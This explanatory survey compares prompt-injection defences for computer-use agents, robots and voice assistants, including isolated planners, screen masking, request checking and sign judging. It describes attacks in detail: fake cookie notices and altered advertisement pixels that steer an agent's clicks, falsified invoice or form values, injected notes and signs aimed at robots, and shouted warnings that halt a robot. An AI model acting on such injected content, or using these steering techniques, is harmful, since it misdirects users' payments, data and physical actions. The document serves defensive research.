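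The researchers also tested an alternative based on FIDES, in which the planner writes one step at a time. It still can't see the screen, but it can read the answers to a limited number of true-or-false questions. Without the limit, it could ask enough questions to reconstruct the screen bit by bit. This version solved 66.7% of the 60 tasks within five attempts, about the same as the single program, but only 33.3% in one attempt. Replanning helped little because the planner learned so little between steps. Each step also sent the whole history to the planner again. On 17 tasks, this version used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost about $76, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many and cost about $5.40. These costs exclude the perception model, which ran locally.

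### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Later systems let the planner see the parts of the screen that a stranger couldn't have written. On a shopping site, for example, the site's owner writes the menus and form labels, while reviews and advertisements come from others. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers the untrusted parts with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page.

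The agent then works step by step as usual. If it needs something hidden behind a placeholder, it asks a quarantined model for a typed answer, such as a number or a date. On ten purpose-built websites, masking largely preserved the success rates of three commercial models, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost of running without it. On the software-hosting platform GitLab, the agents failed some tasks that depended on free text, such as saying what feature a user had requested. They regained the lost performance when they could request free text and a user approved each piece.

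*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with CaMeL's programs. At every step, the planner looks at the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action only. Suppose the user wants to copy a customer review into a product's description field. The program sets the action and the field, and it retrieves the review as sealed text that the planner never reads. Another model finds the field on the masked screen, so the review can't redirect the click. If the review contains an instruction to paste it somewhere else, the system copies that instruction into the description with the rest of the review.

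*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, a system that extends masking to desktop programs such as the email client Thunderbird. It starts with all content hidden and uncovers only what its rules identify as trusted. Both October studies also reran CaMeL-NOVA, under the name CaMeL-CUA. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when there was no attack, averaged over single attempts. WebArena is a benchmark that uses working copies of websites.

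| Test | Undefended | CaMeL-CUA | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 OSWorld tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% (SA-CUA) |
| 36 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% (SA-CUA) |
| 400 WebArena tasks, average of three models | 55.1% | 13.2% | 53.6% (Secure-CUA) |

CaMeL-CUA kept about 14% of the undefended performance on OSWorld and 24% on WebArena. These results are much closer to the 28.4% from a single attempt than to the headline 57%. Both teams were presenting rival systems and may have put less work into tuning CaMeL-CUA. On WebArena, it also used GPT-5 as its planner, while the other two systems ran on newer models such as Claude Opus 5. But on OSWorld, it used the same two newer planners as SA-CUA and completed only about three of the 36 tasks with either.

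CaMeL-CUA did better when the steps were few and predictable. In another of Seip and colleagues' tests, it completed 61% or 74% of tasks that only required commenting on or reacting to a post, depending on the planner. When it had to read a forum thread, file or chat and then install or configure something, the rates fell to 18.5% and 27.7%, while an undefended agent completed more than 95%. Many runs failed because the program tried to click an unclickable GitHub link. An agent that could see the screen might have copied the address instead, but the planner hadn't written a branch for that. No attack in these tests succeeded against either CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA.

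Planning once saves tokens. In the WebArena tests, CaMeL-CUA used about half as many as the undefended agent, although it took almost three times as long. Foerster and colleagues' figure is higher, at 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, possibly because their defended runs included five attempts per task. Secure-CUA used 10% more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long. SA-CUA used 4.2 times as many, even after reusing stored parts of its prompt.

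The main drawback of showing the planner part of the screen is that somebody has to decide which parts are safe. CaMeL-NOVA's planner sees none of the screen, so its control flow doesn't depend on such a decision. With masking, one wrong label can let an attacker's text reach the planner. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labels by hand. Nikolić and colleagues did the same for their main tests, and needed 15 to 30 rules for each real website.

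A language model can propose the rules from a page's structure after software has removed the text, but results are mixed. Nikolić and colleagues found that a model missed between 0% and 8.5% of element groups on three sites. Seip and colleagues tested the same approach on more varied web pages, where it left 37% or 44% of the untrusted free text visible, depending on the model. They counted individual elements instead of groups and defined untrusted content more broadly, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Their own method left none of about 6,500 such elements visible, but it hid 62% to 77% of the trusted ones. This probably contributes to SA-CUA's lower success on OSWorld, because the agent can't use hidden buttons.

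*Prismata* (2026) describes a related defence that restricts what a web agent may do with untrusted parts of a page, but the defence reads the page as text and doesn't handle screenshots.

### When the steps are written on the screen

Some tasks don't suit this design, however good the planner is. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions on the screen, the planner can't write the steps without reading those instructions, and reading them would give whoever wrote them control of the plan. Foerster and colleagues recognise this as a fundamental limit, but argue that it affects fewer tasks than it seems to, because a planner can often use a set of checks written in advance instead of reading the screen.

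*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) partly supports them, reporting that every task in the WebArena benchmark fits a program written in advance and that 81% need no language model while the program runs. Yet CaMeL-CUA completed only 13% of the 400 WebArena tasks in Choudhary and colleagues' test. The paper's analysis assumes that websites offer functions with known effects, such as one that posts a comment, and most don't. Many of CaMeL-CUA's failures may therefore come from having to click through an unseen page rather than from the logic of the tasks. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends complete plans for uniform, highly structured systems, such as business software, and step-by-step planning for websites that change or whose data determine the next action.

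SA-CUA lets the planner use some information from the screen. Suppose a user wants "the Python package discussed in this thread". The thread is the only source for the name, so an attacker who posts there can choose the package. If the user instead asks for a package that prints coloured text in the terminal, the system can check the name it finds in the thread. The quarantined model reads a name from the thread, and another model, which hasn't seen the thread, predicts the name. Ordinary software then compares the two, and the planner may read and use the name only if they match. Someone posting in the thread can make this check fail but can't get a different package accepted.

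Before it starts, SA-CUA uses a classifier to find requests too vague for such checks and asks the user to be more specific. That doesn't help when the missing information exists only in untrusted content. On the ten websites built for the masking study, SA-CUA completed about half of the ordinary tasks, compared with more than 90% for an undefended agent, partly because many tasks required acting on information it couldn't verify. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding a laptop that meets some condition and buying it. Often the agent can learn whether the laptop meets the condition only from the seller's description, so it has to trust the seller, ask the user or not buy the laptop.

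## What can an attacker still do when no instruction gets through?

An attacker can still cause the perception module to report something false. Isolation keeps text on a screen from adding steps to the plan, but the system still has to act on the module's reports when it carries out the plan. Even a plain "yes", which can't contain a command, can send a program down the wrong path if it is wrong, much as false LiDAR readings made a simulated robot turn or stop.

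In branch steering, the attacker makes the perception module report something false so that a legitimate plan takes the branch the attacker wants. The invoice for 840 euros that the module read as 84 was a simple case. Programs that operate a computer give the attacker many more opportunities. In an average CaMeL-NOVA plan, about 24 of the 40 branches depend on what a model reports about the screen.

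Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering against their own system. They assumed an attacker who controls only part of a page, such as an advertisement, but knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. This worst case is plausible because people use any given website for a limited number of things, and planners tend to handle routine steps in similar ways.

### A fake cookie notice and an altered advertisement

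The first demonstration exploited the routine that browsing plans use to close cookie notices. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The perception module returned the fake notice's position, the program clicked there, and the browser opened the attacker's page.

The attack added nothing to the plan, which already included a click on a cookie notice. The perception module found something that looked like one. The program also doesn't track its progress through the task. It runs the same routine on each new page, so an attacker can put the fake notice on a page that the agent will reach later.

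In the second demonstration, the attacker altered the pixels of an advertisement at the top of a page on drugs.com. The plan required the link to a database of natural products, but the perception module returned the position of a link to one particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The click landed on a genuine link outside the advertisement, so its position was not suspicious. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a drug company could use such an image to draw agents to its product pages.

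This image attack required the weights of the perception model, UI-TARS, which anyone can download. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a single page, which shows that it is possible but not how often it would work.

### Two checks on the perception module

The researchers then tried two ways of catching false reports. In one, a separate model compares the proposed click with the page's code, which may identify an area as an advertisement even if it looks like a cookie notice in the picture. In the other, a second vision-language model, usually from a different company, uses the screenshot to check whether the first model's answer fits the request. If either check finds a problem, the agent stops.

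| | Fake notices caught | Normal tasks wrongly stopped | Cost for 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | $5.40 |
| Page's code | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | $11.57 |
| Second model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | $18.37 |

The attack against the first check used a simple advertisement consisting of an image and a link, while the attack against the second used a format in which advertisers supply their own code. This format defeats the first check because it lets the attacker influence the page's code as well as the picture.

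Each check was tested on only ten attacks, so a check that caught five could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Foerster and colleagues also attribute some of the attack's failures to the plan itself. For instance, when a plan searched specifically for a button, it found none in the simple advertisement, which contained only a picture of one.

The false alarms accumulated over up to five attempts per task, so the rate for a single attempt was lower. Nearly all occurred in browser tasks, where the checks mistook real cookie notices for fake ones. The researchers describe a trade-off in which a check that looks for only one kind of fake misses other attacks, while a broader check stops more legitimate work.

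Neither check caught the altered image on drugs.com, even after the researchers tuned the second model to allow many false alarms. They had hoped that an image prepared for one model would not fool another, because Schaeffer and others found in 2024 that such images rarely transfer between models. But the image only had to make the first model give an answer that sounded reasonable, which the second model then accepted.

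### Why a rule can't judge a click

In text agents, CaMeL's labels and rules can stop some false values. For example, a rule can check whether the recipient of "Send this file to X" is in the user's address book. But `click(450, 320)` contains only two coordinates, so a rule can't check what the click will do until something interprets the screen.

The labels don't help either, because the perception module always gets the position of a click from the screen, which may include content from strangers. Every position is therefore untrusted, and a rule based on the labels would block either every click or none.

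In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch between policies and clicks the semantic gap. A rule could allow clicks at one position and forbid them elsewhere, but a click at the same position does something different on another page or at another screen size. Restricting more meaningful commands is also difficult. When the researchers stopped a browser agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site and clicked on the result.

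A developer could have another model interpret the screen and then apply a rule to its interpretation. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks the picture around each click and, separately, the agent's stated reason for clicking. They tested it on 20 scenarios, half of them harmful, with neutral buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". The check on the agent's reasons caught every harmful click, but the picture check caught none, because a button that sends stolen passwords looks the same as one that sends a weekly report.

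That second result gives little reassurance against branch steering, because the program's stated reason for the click, accepting cookies, is innocent and true. The guard also checks each click separately, so it can't detect harm that builds up over several clicks that are safe on their own.

An agent can interpret a page correctly and still act on outdated information. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes an agent that chooses its action from a snapshot of the page and carries it out after the page has changed. An attacker who can change the page at the right moment can misdirect the action without using an instruction or a misleading picture.

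### Checking the request that a click sends

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that clicks cause rather than the clicks themselves. When a click on a website has a lasting effect, the browser normally sends a request to the site's server, and that request, unlike the click, has a meaning. On Amazon, for example, the request that places an order goes to a different address from the one that displays the shopping cart. The site's developers state what each kind of request does in a list called an "agent sitemap". Software in the browser can then allow the agent to view the cart but not to order.

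Meng and colleagues say this blocks branch steering, since the software never relies on how the page looks. It does stop a misdirected click from carrying out a forbidden operation. But they leave tracking false data out of scope, so an attacker can still get the agent to carry out a permitted operation with the wrong details.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, combined request checks with isolated planning. Their system, COBRA, works in three steps:

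1. The planner writes a program with branches, as in CaMeL-NOVA, before any part of the system sees untrusted content.
2. Still without seeing the screen, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites, operations and values it may use.
3. While the program runs, ordinary software inspects each outgoing web request and tool call and blocks any that exceed the current branch's limits.

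For example, if a branch permits a $40 payment, a request for $80 fails regardless of the perception module's output. The permissions also expire when the program leaves the branch.

The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in medical doses, and tested 199 attacks on them. Of the 74 attacks that could also run against agents other than COBRA, 67 (91%) succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 (88%) against CaMeL-NOVA, so isolating the planner made almost no difference to attacks of this kind. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA, which blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs without an attack.

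The zero should be treated with some caution, because the same team designed the benchmark around the protections COBRA offers. The planner also has to write the right limits. The researchers checked 30 cases by hand and found the limits correct in 28. In one of the other two, the limits allowed an operation the user hadn't authorised.

COBRA also depends heavily on site descriptions that hardly any websites publish. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. On an existing benchmark of web attacks, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without site descriptions and none succeeded with them. COBRA could not stop two further attacks with or without descriptions, because the request was permitted and only the meaning of its text was harmful.

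Some important values never appear in a request. A checkout request may list only the items, so COBRA would have to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement could imitate it. ceLLMate can read the total from the page's code, but only on sites whose developer has specified where to find it. Desktop programs are harder still, because they can send an email or overwrite a file without making a web request for the software to inspect.

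Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA doesn't establish whether the condition for a branch is true. If a user wants to buy a laptop only if it has a certain feature, a false description can still trigger the purchase, though COBRA can make sure the agent buys from the right shop at a permitted price.

### Text that people or other programs read later

Besides branch steering, an attacker can use sealed text to influence the user, for example through a summary that recommends visiting a malicious website. The user then performs the harmful action without the agent having done anything wrong. Willison points out that language models are good at persuasive language, so it is unsafe to assume that a user's requests are always free of an attacker's influence.

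Other programs may also read the attacker's text, as could happen in the calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues built. Its planner receives only a list of possible times, while a description of the meeting stays in a sealed variable. Once both sides agree on a time, the system copies that description into the user's calendar, which the planner is allowed to read. Unless the system tracks which entries came from outsiders, the planner could read the attacker's text the next time it arranges a meeting. The researchers tested each email exchange separately, so their result of no successful attacks doesn't cover attacks that carry over from one exchange to a later one.

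A developer can close this gap by keeping the label on the text wherever the text goes. That is feasible inside one system, but the label is likely to disappear when the text enters a calendar, a shared document or another company's assistant.

### Wrong values in permitted actions

An attacker can also change a value that the plan uses, such as the account number on the photographed invoice, without changing which branches the plan takes. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, attacks that changed only a value in a form, and not the action or its destination, succeeded 96% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA.

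For text agents, a rule can forbid this before the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in formal logic, which in simplified notation is:

always( payment ⇒ not (payee untrusted or amount untrusted) )

Under this rule, neither the payee nor the amount of any payment in the plan may come from an untrusted source. Software can't check every rule before the plan runs, because some facts, such as who has access to a shared file, are available only at run time. The researchers could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in advance.

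This rule would also block the request to pay a photographed invoice, because both values come from the photograph. Such conflicts are common. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, both CaMeL and their extension blocked 17, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. If a task is blocked, the agent has to ask the user or give up.

If a request lacks a critical value, such as a delivery address, COBRA's planner asks the user for it before starting. In a test of 11 such tasks, the system completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the value. When the user told it to use the address on file, it completed none, because it had no trusted way to read the record. It stopped safely every time, but being unable to use a saved address makes the assistant less convenient.

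Typed answers leave a similar gap. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, for example, relies on median review scores. One dishonest review can't move the median far, but an attacker who posts more reviews than all the honest customers combined can set it to any value on the scale, and every number will have the correct form. Jacob and colleagues regard such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection.

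A limit on each action may also fail to limit the total. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to make purchases under $50 and buys two carts at $49 each, so they let a rule count how many times an action has happened. COBRA checks each request against its limits but doesn't count repeated requests.

### How much does the plan confine the attacker?

Defenders of isolated planning can reply that these attacks are much narrower than ordinary prompt injection. The attacker can't write a new plan and must work within the user's. Foerster and colleagues rank attackers' goals by what the plan must already contain and how many false reports the attacker needs.

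| Goal | What the plan must contain | False reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open the attacker's website | A routine step, such as accepting cookies | One |
| Make the task fail | A search for something on the screen | One |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that already does this | At least two |
| Steal data | One step that reads data and another that sends it | At least two |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | – | Impossible |

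For a money transfer, the attacker would probably have to falsify both the recipient and the position of the button that confirms the payment. The two false details would have to be consistent, and the user would have to be logged in at the time.

Needing two deceptions to succeed makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how reliable each one is. If they are independent and each works half the time, both work 25% of the time. If each works 90% of the time, both work 81% of the time. They may not be independent, since the same model reads both from the same page. The attacker also doesn't always need two. If the plan copies the recipient from a page, the attacker can falsify that one value and let the agent find the genuine button. The 96% success rate for altered form values suggests this is a serious possibility.

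The protection in the last row of the table is also weaker than it seems. The program can't run a command that the planner didn't write, but one of the commands the planner did write is "click". In Zingrillo and colleagues' benchmark, one group of attacks tried to introduce an action outside the plan, and these succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA 89% of the time. The program probably ran only planned clicks, but some of them landed on things the planner had never considered. Confining an agent to its plan is a strong restriction when its commands have fixed meanings, but a much weaker one when it clicks, unless something also checks the resulting requests.

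Inspecting the plan in advance has a similar limit. A person or a program can confirm that a plan for looking up the weather never types a password or sends an email, which rules out a great deal of harm. But the line of the plan that closes a cookie notice looks the same whether the notice will be real or fake, so inspection can't detect an attack that uses a fake notice.

The remaining risk is small when every branch has an acceptable outcome and the values that matter come from the user or a trusted record. An agent that looks up a weather forecast in a browser with no logged-in accounts might return the wrong forecast or end up on an advertiser's page. Even then, the easiest attacks are also the most general. A fake cookie notice can work whatever the task, so a single advertisement could divert many agents, and the advertiser could profit even if no single user loses much.

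The risk is larger when the task involves paying, sending or deleting, and the agent learns the details from material that a stranger can change. In the invoice example, a list of known suppliers and a limit of 99.99 euros keep the loss from one payment small. If the agent pays twelve invoices under the same rule, the possible loss rises to 1,199.88 euros. If it also takes the account number from the photograph, a false one sends the money to the attacker. The agent's summary would repeat the false number, so asking the user to approve the payment helps only if they compare the details with a source the attacker couldn't change, such as the supplier's account number in the user's own records.

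## Can robots and voice assistants be built this way?

Parts of the design carry over to robots and voice assistants, but no published system of either kind appears to isolate its planner fully from what the system perceives. Liu, Guo and colleagues reviewed 61 defences for robots and similar machines up to August 2026 and described none that does this. Most of the defences, 46, cover the late stage where a decision becomes an action, and only five cover signs and other writing in the robot's surroundings.

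### One network or several parts

A modular robot divides the work among separate programs. Detectors find objects in the camera's picture, mapping software tracks their positions, a planner chooses the next step and a controller moves the motors. A developer can put a boundary in front of the planner that lets only typed output through. If someone asks the robot to fetch a cup, the planner might receive a list of objects, each with a position and a type from a fixed list. A note on the table with a written order would reach the planner as the label "paper" and three coordinates.

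The boundary exists only if the developer enforces it. Dorzhiev's simulated robot was modular, but its perception programs gave the planner transcripts of signs and speech, so the attacks got through. A strict boundary also limits the planner to the information the list covers. It can't take account of a crack in the cup or a puddle on the floor unless somebody included cracks and puddles in the list beforehand.

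A vision-language-action model replaces most of these programs with one network, which turns images and a command directly into movements. It can use details that nobody put on a list, and no information gets lost between programs. But the image and the command pass through the same layers, so software can't check what passes from perception to planning. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that such a model may never produce a plan to inspect, and that its explanation can sound harmless even after an attack has changed its movements.

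The only boundary left is between the network and the motors. Ordinary software there can limit speed and force, keep an arm inside its working area and stop it before a collision. It can't detect that the arm is putting fruit into the wrong basket, because that movement is as safe as the right one. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest designing future models to output more information for outside checks, such as their uncertainty or a risk estimate. But the same network would produce this information, so an attack could corrupt it too.

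A developer could also combine the two designs, with an isolated planner choosing each step and a vision-language-action model carrying it out. Text in the camera's view could still disrupt a step, much as a planned click can land on the wrong button, but it could not add a step to the plan.

### Defences that stop short of isolation

Some simpler defences have worked well in tests. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three against the printed notes in their robot arm's sorting task. The first warned the model in the prompt to ignore writing in the scene. The second had the same model check the finished plan in a separate call. The third used optical character recognition to find text in the photograph and cover it with a plain colour. The table shows the attack success rate over 1,800 trials per model.

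| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text covered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning helped GPT-4o least. When the user spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time. The second check wasn't independent, because the checking model received the same photograph, including the note.

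Covering the text comes closest to isolation, and none of the 5,400 attacks against it succeeded. But the notes were printed sheets, always in the same place and photographed from above, so the text was probably easy to find. The scan might have missed skewed lettering like DeepKeep's. The planner also received the rest of the picture, where an attacker could alter the pixels. Covering the text didn't impair the sorting of plastic fruit, but a robot that fetches medicine needs to read labels.

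In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested a different check, in which a language model judges plans that may come from a compromised planner. The judge receives the plan and a description of the robot's surroundings, which the method assumes is correct. PROTEA therefore doesn't test separating perception from planning, and it can't catch a plan based on false perception.

The researchers hid harmful actions, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker, in ordinary household plans. Grok-3-mini, judging each plan as a whole, caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, and 92.9% of the plans it flagged were harmful. Phi-4 caught only 50.7%. PROTEA's method, which checks one action at a time and tracks changes in the surroundings, helped weaker judges such as Phi-4, but with Grok-3-mini it caused many more false alarms, and only 68.9% of the flagged plans were harmful. The judge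 checks for danger, so a plan that puts fruit in the wrong basket would probably pass.

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested a separation between robots. Two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. In the original design, a single call to GPT-4o-mini received both robots' observations and chose both their actions. The researchers added text to Alice's observations that was meant to get a mug and an egg broken. Bob took part in the attack in three of five runs, although Bob's own observations contained nothing about breaking them. The model gave Bob an average of 3.4 harmful actions, compared with 0.8 for Alice.

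When each robot had its own call, Bob did not misbehave in any of five runs. Alice remained compromised and averaged 4.4 harmful actions, and the share of the attacker's goals achieved fell from 90% to 50%. Five runs is a very small sample, but Bob had misbehaved in all five earlier runs with a shared call, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The robots still shared a task list and a memory. The attacker's goals got into the task list in three of the five runs, but Bob ignored them. The researchers then wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a way to help with Bob's own task. Its false claim entered the shared memory in all five runs, and Bob acted on it in one of them, after finishing the real work. In all these tests the researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so a real sign might work less often.

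*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a stricter design for teams of software agents. Each agent has an isolated planner. Untrusted data can still determine which planned branch runs, but it can't enter the instructions that one agent gives another. A similar design for robots would protect Alice as well as Bob, because neither planner would read the injected text.

### Signs that a robot should obey

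A car should obey a stop sign or a police officer's raised hand, and a delivery robot should heed a "wet floor" notice. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* describes three signs with the same instruction to turn right. One leads traffic around a roadblock, one has nothing to do with the journey, and one is an attacker's attempt to send the car off a cliff. A filter that examines only the wording can't tell them apart.

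Typed output solves part of the problem. A detector can report one item from a list, such as "stop sign", and the plan can specify in advance what the car does next. Someone who puts up a fake stop sign can then make the car stop but can't choose where it goes. A handwritten notice about wet paint is harder to handle this way, because nobody can list every useful notice in advance.

The same study measured the effect of removing all such writing. Each picture given to an image-editing agent running on GPT-4o carried either a helpful notice, such as a copyright warning, or a misleading instruction. The table shows how often the agent's plan followed the text.

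| Defence | Misleading text | Helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| Remove all instructions from the picture | 0% | 0% |
| Separate judge | 1.1% | 99.0% |

The last row shows the researchers' own defence, which makes three model calls. The first transcribes any writing or symbols, the second compares them with the user's request and classifies them as helpful or misleading, and the third writes the plan. Across seven models, misleading text succeeded about 2.5% of the time on average, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful notices. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the system also followed a handwritten warning about wet paint that GPT-4o had ignored without the defence.

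However, the judge reads whatever the attacker wrote, so this design doesn't isolate the attacker's text. Transcription without a judge made some models more vulnerable, raising the success rate of misleading text from 5.5% to 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pixel changes computed with the target model's weights still succeeded against the full system between 34% and 56% of the time.

If the judge labels a sign helpful, the planner sets aside the user's request and acts on the sign alone. A single wrong label therefore gives whoever wrote the sign control over the whole plan.

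Liu, Guo and colleagues propose finer control. Each piece of information would carry a record of its source, the authority of that source, the time it arrived, evidence of its integrity and the decisions it may influence. Writing in the surroundings could inform the robot's understanding of the scene but not override the user's goal. Another robot could report something, but the report would need independent confirmation before it changed a shared map. Developers would then have to decide which source may change which action, as well as whether a text is an instruction. The rules for a delivery robot might look like this:

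| Source | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in owner | The destination | Speed limits near people |
| Printed notice | The route, by closing off an area | The destination |
| Person nearby | Whether the robot pauses | The destination or the route |
| Another robot | The map, once the robot's own sensors agree | The task |

This extends the labels that CaMeL and FIDES attach to data. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to scrutinise those exceptions. The same difficulty would arise here, because a robot would need an exception for almost every useful sign.

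The labels would also be harder to assign. Software can record which website a text came from, but a camera can't record who put up a sign. A car could compare a stop sign with a map of known signs, but the map wouldn't include temporary signs at roadworks. A uniform doesn't prove that its wearer is a police officer. Liu, Guo and colleagues present their proposal as a direction for research and don't test it.

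### Plans for a world that doesn't wait

A web page usually stays the same until the next click, but a street can change within a second, such as when a child runs in front of a car. CaMeL-NOVA's plans already needed many branches for ordinary desktop tasks, and nobody could list every situation that a plan for driving would have to cover.

A plan written in advance can still work if it leaves fast reactions to other software. The planner sets a destination and limits such as a top speed and a minimum distance from people. A controller then adjusts the movement many times a second using only distances and positions, and it can brake without a new plan. Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend a similar division for safety checks, with fast geometric checks on every movement and slower checks by large models less often, or when something looks unusual. Language models are poorly suited to fast reactions,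 and the researchers who built the three-call system acknowledge that its delay could be a problem in driving.

This division works when the developer has provided the right reaction, such as braking, waiting or going around an obstacle. It fails when the robot needs a new plan based on what it reads. If a road is closed and handwritten signs mark a diversion, the route exists only on the signs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes the same limit for software. The robot could stop and ask its owner, which may be fine for a parcel delivery but not for a drone with a low battery.

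Fast control also depends on accurate distance readings, and isolating the planner does nothing to protect those.

### Can a voice assistant treat sound as mere data?

A voice assistant can't treat everything its microphone picks up as data, because the user's commands are sound too. But a developer could have the user give commands through another channel, such as a phone app, and treat all sound from the microphone as data. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested something close to this on a simulated home robot. They inserted short safety warnings, of the kind anyone might shout, into the transcript of what the robot heard, to try to make it stop working.

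They compared three ways of giving the robot its operator's commands: in the same transcript as other sounds, in that transcript with speakers labeled as verified or unknown, and separately as text. The table shows how often a single warning stopped the robot.

| Model | Shared transcript | Speakers labelled | Operator's commands separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
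| GPT-5 Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

InternVL was the only model that clearly benefited from labelling the speakers. Separating the operator's commands brought the lowest rate for every model, but the warnings still reached the planner as text. These averages cover 15 warnings and seven prompts, most of which included some defence, so they understate the risk to an undefended robot. With a prompt that treated sound as trusted, the five most effective warnings stopped the robot between 45% and 84% of the time, depending on the model.

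Telling the models to treat all sound as unreliable cut the average success rate of those five warnings from 68% to 12%. But all four models then responded to less than 7% of genuine hazards. For a robot that works near people, this could be worse than the attack, since anyone should be able to stop it by shouting.

Typed output might offer a compromise. A small classifier could report only that someone has shouted a warning, and the plan could make the robot pause and check its other sensors. An attacker with a loudspeaker could still keep interrupting the robot but couldn't give it a new task. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model, including such a classifier, but they tested only changes to the prompt.

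Their results suggest that checking warnings against other sensors would help. Warnings about a spill or a child, which the robot could compare with its camera image, stopped it only about 2% of the time. A warning about an overheating motor stopped it 11% of the time. The camera couldn't confirm or rule out that warning, but a temperature sensor could have.

For ordinary commands, an assistant has to work out who is speaking, whether the words are meant for it and what that person is allowed to request. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio agents, reports that current defences handle these questions through separate mechanisms, and that text methods such as StruQ need an extra binding step to work on sound.

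If a system could reliably tell which words the user spoke, it could send them to the planner and all other speech to a quarantined model that returns typed answers. Attackers would then gain the most by faking the user's voice, because speech from a good enough clone would go straight to the planner.

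## How should these defences be tested?

Developers and researchers make two kinds of claim about these defences. A structural claim is that a class of attack can't happen if certain assumptions hold. For example, text on a screen can't add a step to a CaMeL-NOVA plan. A measured claim is that attacks failed, or mostly failed, in a test. For example, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's hopeful headline about Opus 5 presents this measured result almost as a structural one.

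*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted AI models, points out that structural guarantees don't depend on whether the model resists injection. Some of these guarantees hold only up to a numerical limit. RobustRAG, for example, answers questions from retrieved documents by processing each passage separately and then combining the answers. This way, corrupted passages provably can't change the result as long as their number stays within that limit.

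A single successful attack means something different for a measured rate than for a guarantee. In one comparison, Anthropic found one extra success in 2,800 attempts and reasonably treated it as noise. But one extra step in a CaMeL-NOVA plan would show that an assumption behind the guarantee was false or that the software had a bug.

Cheng and Tsao conclude that their two-agent email system works no matter how convincing an injection is. But its structure guarantees only that the agent that reads email can't send any. The other agent could still send an unauthorised email, so the complete design's zero attack success rate is a measured result rather than a guarantee.

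### What an isolated planner takes for granted

The guarantee for an isolated planner depends on the assumptions that the user's request is honest, the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and no untrusted text reaches the planner.

The planner follows whatever arrives as the user's request, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text also passes on any instruction in it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences that work outside the model and found that none specified well enough how to decide where each piece of text came from. Testers can include requests with pasted text and check whether the system treats that text as data, though software can't establish that a request is honest.

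The planner also reads a description of each tool before it writes a plan. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a malicious developer could put an instruction in a tool's description to make agents prefer that tool. To check that the descriptions can be trusted, someone has to review them and make sure that the agent loads only the reviewed versions.

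Narisetty and colleagues hold the interpreter to a standard from 1972, which requires software that enforces a security policy to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The original CaMeL includes no formal verification, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. Their extension checks plans, but developers still have to test the interpreter that runs them. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, which leak private data by routes that the labels don't track. One used an error that the attacker could trigger.

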